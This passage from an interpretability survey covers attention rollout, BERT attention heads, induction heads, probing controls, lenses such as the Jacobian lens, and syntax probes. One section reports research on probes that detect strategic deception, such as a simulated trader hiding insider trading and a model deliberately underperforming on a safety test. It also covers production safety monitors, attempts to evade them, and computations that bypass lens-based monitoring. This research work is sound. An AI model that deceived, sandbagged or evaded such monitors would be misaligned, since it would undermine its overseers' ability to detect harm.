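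Norm-based analysis corrects the reading of one layer. In a deep network, the activation for "good" at layer 6 already contains information from many other tokens, which is the difficulty that the LSTM had caused. To trace attention back to the input words, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout. They average the weights over the heads in each layer, mix in the identity matrix to represent the part of the activation that passes straight through the residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

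> A = 0.5 × (attention weights) + 0.5 × (identity)
>
> rollout after L layers = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Suppose that in each of two layers "good" attends to "not" with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4, while "not" attends only to itself. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix changes the weights for "good" to 0.3 on "not" and 0.7 on itself. After the second layer, the share of "good" that comes from "not" is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

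Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last layer, raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, and rollout had 0.71. Rollout had little advantage on a small version of BERT fine-tuned for sentiment, where its correlation with gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

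Rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. It also gives the same map whichever output is being explained. Abnar and Zuidema warned that GPT-style models would need an adjustment, because early tokens are visible to every later token and so collect more attention. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and measured how well it found the relevant passage for a question. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention scores and records the effect on the output. Researchers still use rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to a transformer that predicts a single number, and cautions that "information flow" in the paper means flow as rollout defines it, not exactly how the hidden states develop.

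### What individual heads do

While this argument went on, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) used attention weights to study what BERT had learned about language, rather than to explain its predictions. For that purpose, finding a head that tracks grammar is a discovery even if BERT doesn't always use it.

"What Does BERT Look At?" (2019) treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a ready-made classifier whose output is the word that gets the most attention. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs, as "letter" to "wrote" in "She wrote the letter", with 86.8% accuracy. Always choosing the word at the best fixed distance gave 40.0%. Another head linked nouns to words like "the" with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7% for the best fixed distance. No head was good at grammar as a whole. The best one scored 34.5% over all relations, against 26.3% for always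 choosing the next word. With 144 heads and many relations, some good matches will occur by chance, but probably not with margins as wide as the first two.

BERT's input contains a marker, written [SEP], after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to these markers, whereas two tokens in a text of 128 would get about 1.6% if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues concluded that a head attends to [SEP] as a "no-op" when its function doesn't apply. For example, the head that links objects to verbs mostly attended to [SEP] when the current word was not a noun. The gradients supported this conclusion, since from layer 5 upwards, small changes in attention to [SEP] hardly changed BERT's output. Clark and colleagues also considered whether the markers collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, but rejected this because the markers' own attention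 went almost entirely to themselves and each other.

Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the value vectors of [SEP] are short and tend to be shortest where the attention weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). A head can therefore give [SEP] nearly all its attention while adding almost nothing to the residual stream.

LLMs show a similar pattern at the start of the text. Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers now call such a token an attention sink. The no-op explanation also fits here, because softmax forces the weights to add up to one, and a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. [SEP] is always available in BERT, while the first token in a GPT-style model is the only one visible from every position. Although the gradients on [SEP] are small, removing a sink can still change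 a head's output substantially. If a head gives 0.90 to the sink and 0.06 and 0.04 to two other tokens, removing the sink raises those two to 0.60 and 0.40, so the head adds much more of their information to its output.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggested in 2020 that someone might design an attention mechanism that collects almost nothing without relying on a marker. One such design, softmax-1, adds 1 to the sum that softmax divides by. If five tokens all have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each of them 20%, but softmax-1 gives each about 4%, so the head collects little. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that ordinary softmax heads not focused on the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones, and that softmax-1 reduces this.

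### Removing heads

An attention head can track direct objects without affecting the model's output. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested for such effects by removing heads from translation models. Each model's encoder, which processes the English sentence, had 48 heads. Some attended to the previous or next word, some followed a grammatical relation, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words.

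To find out which heads mattered, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. This pushed training to close the gates on the heads that contributed least. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points from 29.6. With film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model. The heads with recognisable functions were removed last, and a model with 17 heads still had all the functions the team had identified.

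This is interventional evidence, which Clark and colleagues mostly lacked. It shows that a trained network can work with few heads, but it leaves open how much the original network relied on each one, because training continued while the gates closed and some functions moved between heads. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations too. The extra heads were still useful during training. When Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with the reduced number of heads, the translations were worse than those of the pruned models.

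### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in 2021. They started from the weights of tiny models with no MLPs and worked out the algorithm that the heads carried out. Their best-known discovery, the induction head, continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. It needs two heads in different layers, as the sequence A B A B A shows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
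|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Previous token, added by the first head | none | A | B | A | B |

The first head attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the current position. The induction head, in a later layer, then predicts what follows the A at position 5. Its query matches positions whose *previous* token was A, which are positions 2 and 4. Both hold B, so the head copies B and raises B's logit. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A one-layer model can't do this, because the information in the bottom row of the table would not yet be available to the second head.

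An attention map of the induction head would show that position 5 attends to the two Bs but not why, because the reason depends on another head's output one layer earlier.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined whether induction heads account for most in-context learning. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this ability appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither, but they acquired the ability when the researchers changed the architecture so that a key could include the previous token.

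A passage from *Harry Potter* illustrates the change. After the window, models were better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the passage. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs removed almost all in-context learning. They did not run this test on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they rated the evidence there as correlational. As an alternative explanation, they suggested that when induction heads form during training, the models may be learning to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other forms of in-context learning at the same time.

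They defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and it must also raise that token's logit. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attended to that token but lowered its logit. Anyone who looked only at the attention maps would have mistaken these for induction heads. Later circuit research checks a head's effect on the output directly, often with activation patching.

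### Attention weights in 2025 and 2026

People still present attention weights as explanations, usually with more care than before 2019. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and uses the model's attention weights on sentences to explain its predictions. The paper recounts the 2019 argument, supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's position, then tests whether removing the most-attended sentences changes the prediction, much as Serrano and Smith did.

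*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why models sometimes produce a word that the prompt has forbidden, gives a clear case of attention weights failing to explain an LLM's behaviour. When the forbidden word was otherwise a very likely answer, "Do not" got 0.6% of the attention whether the model obeyed or failed, and the forbidden word got 1.2% when it obeyed and 1.1% when it failed. Failure therefore did not come with the expected drop in attention to "Do not" or rise in attention to the forbidden word. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal and warns against treating them as direct evidence of what information the model uses. Kobayashi and colleagues had made a similar argument about BERT.

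Later papers have treated the studies of individual heads in different ways. Olsson and colleagues mention earlier analyses of attention heads only in passing, and refer readers to their previous paper for the connection to their own work. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) credits "mechanistic interpretability" with finding that particular heads specialise in linguistic relations, though one of the two papers it cites for this is the BERT study that Clark and colleagues presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2019.

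## Probes that read information out of hidden states

NLP researchers trained probes on activations to find out what information they contain, which attention weights don't reveal. This work flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). AI companies now also run probes on live conversations.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. The researcher runs several thousand sentences through the model without changing its weights and saves each word's activation at, say, layer 6. Annotators have already marked each word's part of speech, so every saved activation has a label. The researcher trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, using most of the sentences, and tests it on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows where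 accuracy is highest.

The simplest probe is linear. For a yes/no property, it computes

> p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w and b are learned, and σ turns any number into a probability. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. For the smaller BERT, that means learning 769 numbers. Many researchers preferred an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, because a model might encode some properties in a non-linear way. With 45 part-of-speech tags to choose from, such a probe has about 814,000 numbers to learn.

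Even if the probe is 97% accurate, the model may not have learned parts of speech. The activation for "walk" also identifies the word, and a large enough classifier can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. The 97% might then reflect what the probe learned from the annotators' labels, and be only weak evidence about the model.

### Random networks and random labels

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained an MLP probe on the hidden states of an untrained LSTM with random weights. When trained on all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, this probe was only 3 percentage points less accurate at identifying parts of speech than a probe on their best language model. It was 8 points less accurate on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories.

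An untrained LSTM still mixes each word with its neighbours in a random but fixed way, so its hidden states identify the words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had memorised which combinations of words went with which tags, and two further results support this explanation. With only 1% of the labelled sentences, the probe on the untrained network did worse than a rule that gives each word its most common tag, while the best trained model lost only 2 points on part-of-speech tagging. When the probe was trained to predict a neighbouring word instead of a tag, it did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

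Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, used random, untrained networks to combine pretrained word vectors into sentence representations. They found that well-known trained sentence encoders improved surprisingly little on these random encoders.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained model and randomised the labels instead. (Adebayo's sanity checks for saliency maps had used both kinds of randomisation a year earlier.) In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in all contexts. "Film" might always be a preposition and "good" always a plural noun. No grammatical knowledge could help with such tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then define

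> selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on real tags and 93% on random ones, while another scores 96% and 70%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 4 and 26 points. The second probe's 96% is much stronger evidence about the activations than the first probe's 97%, which is weak evidence because that probe can memorise even random tags almost as well.

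The real figures were close to these. Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout, the most common way to restrain a probe (it switches off random units during training), did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did, and it reduced accuracy very little. On another task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP was slightly more accurate with random behaviour than with the real answers.

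Measuring selectivity could also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may be partly because words are easier to identify there.

Control tasks are themselves an imperfect test of probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) turned a language model into a probe by giving it a trainable prompt. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang had assumed that accuracy on random tags comes entirely from the probe. The paper questions this, because a pretrained model's activations might make random tags easier to learn.

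### Is the information there, or easy to get?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe can be too good. They defined the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount that an activation R reveals about a label T:

> I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average error (its cross-entropy) on the full distribution of data is never lower than H(T | R). In another invented example, H(T) is 4 bits. A linear probe that leaves 0.8 bits of uncertainty shows that the activation holds at least 3.2 bits of information about the label. An MLP that leaves 0.5 bits raises that minimum to 3.5. The MLP gives the better estimate,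 so a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available. Under this definition, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information.

The argument also undermines probing. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. They also contain no less, since two different sentences practically never produce identical activations. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. BERT's activations, a random network's activations and the raw text may therefore all have the same mutual information with grammar, which makes Zhang and Bowman's result much less surprising.

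Pimentel and colleagues proposed measuring how much information BERT adds to a representation that only identifies each word. For parts of speech, they found a gain in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, they found a gain in all eleven, but it was at most 12%. They concluded that researchers needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice has the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is about 5.5 bits if the probe gives 45 possible labels equal probability, and about 0.014 bits if it gives the correct label a probability of 99%.

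Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the bits needed to convey it also count toward the message length. In one version of the method, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob both train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next portion. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. If the property is easy to extract, the probe predicts the labels well early on and the whole message is short. The other version adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly.

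On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's MLP probe had an accuracy of 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. They also measured description length, the number of bits needed to encode both the tags and the probe's weights. It was 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. Description length therefore separates the two tasks clearly. It also stayed stable across ten probe designs, so researchers didn't have to search for a probe that did well on real tags but poorly on random ones.

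Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe underestimates the information present in hidden states, but presence is an easy standard to meet. Hewitt and Liang's concern makes more sense if it is about how easily the information can be extracted. Neither presence nor ease of extraction shows whether the model *uses* the information. Testing that requires an intervention, such as amnesic probing, which removes the property from the activations.

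### Probes for truth

Part-of-speech probes mostly interested people who study language. With LLMs, researchers began to probe whether a model represents a statement as true, which is of wider interest. If models do represent whether statements are true, a probe might reveal that a model is writing something it represents as false.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained an MLP probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the LLM. They didn't use random labels, but holding out a topic deals with part of the same problem, because memorising labels for cities doesn't help a probe classify sentences about chemical elements. The same kind of classifier trained on BERT's activations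 did much worse.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones, and found that they failed to generalise to negated sentences. This could happen if a probe learned whether two names belong together. It would correctly accept "Paris is in France", but would also accept "Paris is not in France". A control task with random labels, which checks whether a probe can memorise, would not have caught this, because the probe has found a real property of the activations that happens to match truth in the training data.

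Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one, without settling on 50% for both. Across ten datasets and six models, the probe was on average 4 points more accurate than asking the model directly. But truth is only one of many properties that differ between the two versions. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant word at random to the texts and found that the method could learn to detect that word instead. Bastings and colleagues used similar planted shortcuts to test saliency methods.

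Results improved somewhat with better data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on simple statements about topics such as cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, and tested them across datasets. Training on statements together with their opposites helped the probes generalise. Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset of nonfactual text, labelled by how likely its last token was, to check that the probes were not just detecting probable text instead of truth. This control is in the spirit of Hewitt and Liang, and it addresses the confusion most likely to arise with an LLM.

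### Deception and production monitors

A model can also mislead by making a true statement, so a deception probe needs different training examples from a truth probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B by instructing the model to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. They then tested the probe on more realistic cases, such as a simulated trader who conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test.

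"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gets 0.5, and the probe got between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chats triggered a false alarm, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. This is impressive generalisation from such simple training data, though the researchers still considered it insufficient as a robust defence. Their main check was the false-alarm rate on unrelated chats, rather than a control task or an untrained network. That rate is a good measure of how often the probe would disrupt ordinary use, but it is weak evidence of whether the probe detects an intention to deceive or just text about deceiving someone.

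Some researchers still run BERT-era controls. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's original control task with random part-of-speech tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to LLMs. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each state's position in the reasoning.

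The paper therefore uses two controls. In the first, all states at the same position share one random label, which a probe can learn only from position. In the second, the real labels are shuffled among states at the same position. Selectivity against the second control, measured as a difference in AUROC, was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, so these probes were clearly detecting more than position. Selectivity averaged 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

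Probes appeal to companies mainly because they need little computation. Llama 3.3 70B has activations of 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while running the model takes about 70 billion. Monitoring every conversation with a second LLM would take far more computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could do serious harm. On more realistic data from other sources, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized LLMs used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

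In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing designs performed poorly when moved from short texts to long ones. Averaging the scores of all tokens could cause this. If 50 tokens in a 100,000-token document have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.0005. Designs that pick out the highest scores did better, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns and attempts to evade the monitor. The work informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini.

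Companies often use a probe as a first filter and a classifier that needs more computation for doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines probes with separate classifiers to block dangerous requests. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computation of a baseline that used a classifier for every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

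Whether a production probe has "learned the task itself" probably matters much less than it did in 2019. The company wants to catch harmful requests, and a probe that learned to detect them itself is as useful as one that reads a concept the model already had. Pimentel's advice to use the best probe suits this purpose well. The company does need to test the probe on new kinds of conversation, because an attacker will look for the ones that the training data left out.

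### Reading activations with the model's own vocabulary

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A lens uses the model's own unembedding matrix to translate an activation from the middle of an LLM into words, so it needs no labels.

The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to a middle layer as though it were the last one:

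> logit lens = softmax(W × norm(h))

The logit lens applies the model's usual rescaling step and then its unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activation, producing a ranked list of tokens. This works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a partial answer may already resemble the final one. But a middle layer can store a concept in a different direction from the final layer. Suppose the middle layer represents "Mars" by the first number of an activation, while the final layer represents it by the second. The logit lens interprets the first number in the final layer's format, so it may return an unrelated token.

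Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) added a translation step to the logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer, they trained a matrix and a constant vector so that the resulting token probabilities matched the model's final output as closely as possible. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, this tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens and was more reliable.

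Because the tuned lens predicts the model's final output, it can show the answer early but miss the steps leading to it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, the model has to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, so it should first work out "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" lower on the list, if it appeared at all. The logit lens found both words in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" before that.

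In the first third of the network, the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens almost entirely because of its constant vector, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens had learned which tokens are common. Earlier probes had the same problem, since a readout trained to predict well may do so without using much information from the activation.

Gurnee and colleagues' alternative, the Jacobian lens, is not trained to predict anything. It measures how a tiny change in an activation at layer ℓ would change the final activation, both at the same token and at later ones. For one prompt, these effects form a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Averaging it over token positions and 1,000 prompts gives one fixed matrix per layer:

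> J_ℓ = average of ∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at layer ℓ, position t), for t′ ≥ t
>
> Jacobian lens = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h))

In the toy case above, J would record that changing the first number early on changes the second number at the end, and the lens would return "Mars". Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens again.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, explains how the tuned lens differs from the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens uses the model's current state to estimate its final representation, so the estimate includes whatever the later layers usually compute. The Jacobian lens estimates which outputs would become slightly more likely if the current concept were slightly stronger. That change is too small to set off further reasoning, so the Jacobian lens stays closer to what is in the activation now.

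On the planet question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues also assembled six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model should compute on the way to its answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six sets, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two. It was the worst of the three methods at predicting the next token, as one might expect from a method meant to find intermediate steps.

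They backed this up with interventions. When the model had silently chosen soccer as its sport, they swapped the lens's "Soccer" direction for its "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. This is a better control than most probing papers have, because it tests whether an equally large change elsewhere would have the same effect. The invited review reports replicating the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

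The Jacobian lens has obvious limitations, however. It has one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". It may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. In about the first third of the network its output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the lens fails to read those layers or they contain nothing that the model could put into words. The lens seems at least partly responsible, because the R-lens, which changes the derivatives using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, gets clearer words from early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine that change with another in their J++ lens. They found that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so they group similar activations, compute a Jacobian for each group and mostly discard the groups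 that give poor readouts.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the average also gives more weight to "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects on later layers point in a consistent direction across contexts. If a feature's effect varies from one context to the next, its effects can cancel out in the average, even if the feature matters a great deal each time.

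Someone still has to interpret the words that the lens produces. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while it copied out a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway, and "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the model before it was trained as an assistant. This looks like annoyance at having failed, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest something similar, but they say they have not shown that the failure causes the word to appear. The instruction alone might be enough. Readouts in plain English are unusually plausible, so it is easy to forget to check whether the interpretation is faithful.

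Other researchers quickly took up the lens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words related to falsehood in the readout to check for unstated doubt about a claim the model has been told to accept. These words appeared when an ordinary model repeated a false fact, but not when the prompt had successfully presented the fact as true. Their presence is more informative than their absence, since the lens could miss a doubt that no single token expresses. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether words about testing in the readout reveal that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. It tries several word lists and takes its layers from the range that Gurnee and colleagues had reported, which avoids choosing the layers that give the best result.

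*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a more direct control on Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model. Erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for a false answer led to 11 reported corrections, while erasing a random direction or the direction for an unrelated word led to none. But some of those 11 answers had already been right or had got worse. The Jacobian lens also found only slightly more suppressed words than the logit lens, for example 25 against 21 in the later middle layers.

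Gurnee and colleagues recommend the Jacobian lens for auditing because it takes little compute and can reveal things that nobody thought to label. They don't consider it sufficient for monitoring because, in their experiments, well-practised computations bypassed the directions that the lens reads. A harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might do the same.

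## What became of the findings about grammar

Before anyone probed language models for deception, NLP researchers mostly wanted to know how much grammar, and later how many facts, a network could learn from plain text. Four results from 2016 to 2019 shaped much of what the field believed about BERT and similar models. Researchers have since rechecked all four on LLMs, though they have tested some of the results much more thoroughly than others.

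### Choosing between "is" and "are"

An English verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns come between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", although the nearest noun is "cabinet". Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor because it differs in number from the subject and can lead people to write "is" by mistake. A model that matched each verb to the noun nearest before it would get many sentences right but fail on every sentence like this one.

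Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether an LSTM could learn subject-verb agreement. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off before a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM on 9% of them to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. On the test sentences it was wrong only 0.83% of the time. But a network given only the common nouns was wrong 4.2% of the time, because the verb's number is easy to predict in most sentences.

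Sentences with attractors were more revealing. With four attractors, the LSTM's error rate was 17.6%, while that of the networks that saw only nouns was as high as 84%. The LSTM had evidently learned something about sentence structure, though it relied heavily on small grammatical words. In sentences with one attractor and a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% when no such word did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

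Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. Linzen and colleagues counted such a network as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. A Google language model with about a billion parameters, among the best of its time, was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. With four attractors, it did worse than always guessing the singular. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn this kind of grammar, and recommended adding explicit grammatical training.

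This conclusion has not held up. Goldberg reported in 2019 that BERT handles English syntax remarkably well, and LLMs became fluent through the kind of training that had seemed insufficient. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that people now almost take grammatical output for granted. It adds that models still seem to struggle with agreement in complicated sentences that people also find hard, perhaps because the models have learned narrower patterns instead of a general rule.

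Recent LLMs make some of the same mistakes as people. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) measures surprisal, or how unexpected a word is, in bits. In sentences like "The key to the cabinets are", the plural noun before the verb lowered the surprisal of the ungrammatical verb by 2.4 bits, making the verb about five times as likely. The effect was much weaker when the subject was plural. People show a similar asymmetry, while the LSTM from 2016 showed only a slight one.

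*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) tests whether models need to know the noun by giving them pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb and whose subject is an invented noun, "wug" or "wugs". Models can't rely on familiar combinations of nouns and verbs here, and the paper concludes that they generalise beyond those combinations.

### Syntax trees from distances

Agreement tests measure a model's behavior. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's activations contain the whole grammatical structure of a sentence. Linguists often draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. Hewitt's blog post about the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the tree, "was" is one link from "chef",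 because the chef is out of food, and four links from "store", even though "store" comes right before it in the sentence.

The structural probe is a matrix B, the same for every sentence. Training adjusts it so that, for any two words with activations hᵢ and hⱼ,

> ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

If B maps "chef" to the point (0, 0), "was" to (1, 0) and "store" to (0, 1.73), the squared distances are 1 between "chef" and "was", 3 between "chef" and "store", and 4 between "store" and "was", as in the tree. Squaring makes this possible because, by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of steps at right angles add up. The researchers recover a tree by joining all the words with the smallest total distance, then count how many of the links match those that annotators drew.

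On newspaper text, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from the larger version of BERT at its best layer. Joining each word to the next one got 48.9%, and a probe on an untrained LSTM got 59.8%. This gap matters because earlier probes for parts of speech had scored well even on random networks. The trees also took up little space, since allowing B more than 64 or 128 of the 1,024 dimensions did not improve the result.

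It is less clear that distance best describes how BERT stores syntax. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a simple parser of the same size with a more traditional design. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, including 11.1 percentage points more in English.

The structural probe still works well enough on LLMs that researchers now use it as a measuring tool. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) feeds grammatical structure into a Qwen and a Llama model, then trains structural probes on 3,000 annotated sentences to see which layers changed. Syntax trees became easier to recover mainly in the lower and upper layers. But *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses more carefully controlled sentences, finds that the probe gets worse as words move further apart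 and when other nouns come between them, the same conditions that made subject-verb agreement a good test.

The syntax tree that a probe can recover from a model is also a poor guide to the model's behavior. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) finds that syntax probe results do not explain how well models perform on targeted grammar tests, and *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a gap between the syntax that LLM layers encode and the syntax the models use. These findings confirm, for the best-known syntactic probe, the old objection that probes can detect information a model doesn't use.

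*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) examines how far apart a probe places the subject and verb of an embedded clause, such as "boy" and "leave" in "She wanted the boy to leave". The probe learned from trees in which this distance is the same for every type of clause. In all 13 LLMs tested, however, it placed the two words closer together than in a baseline sentence when the clause was finite ("said the boy left"), and further apart when it was infinitival ("wanted the boy to leave"). A theory from generative linguistics predicts this difference.

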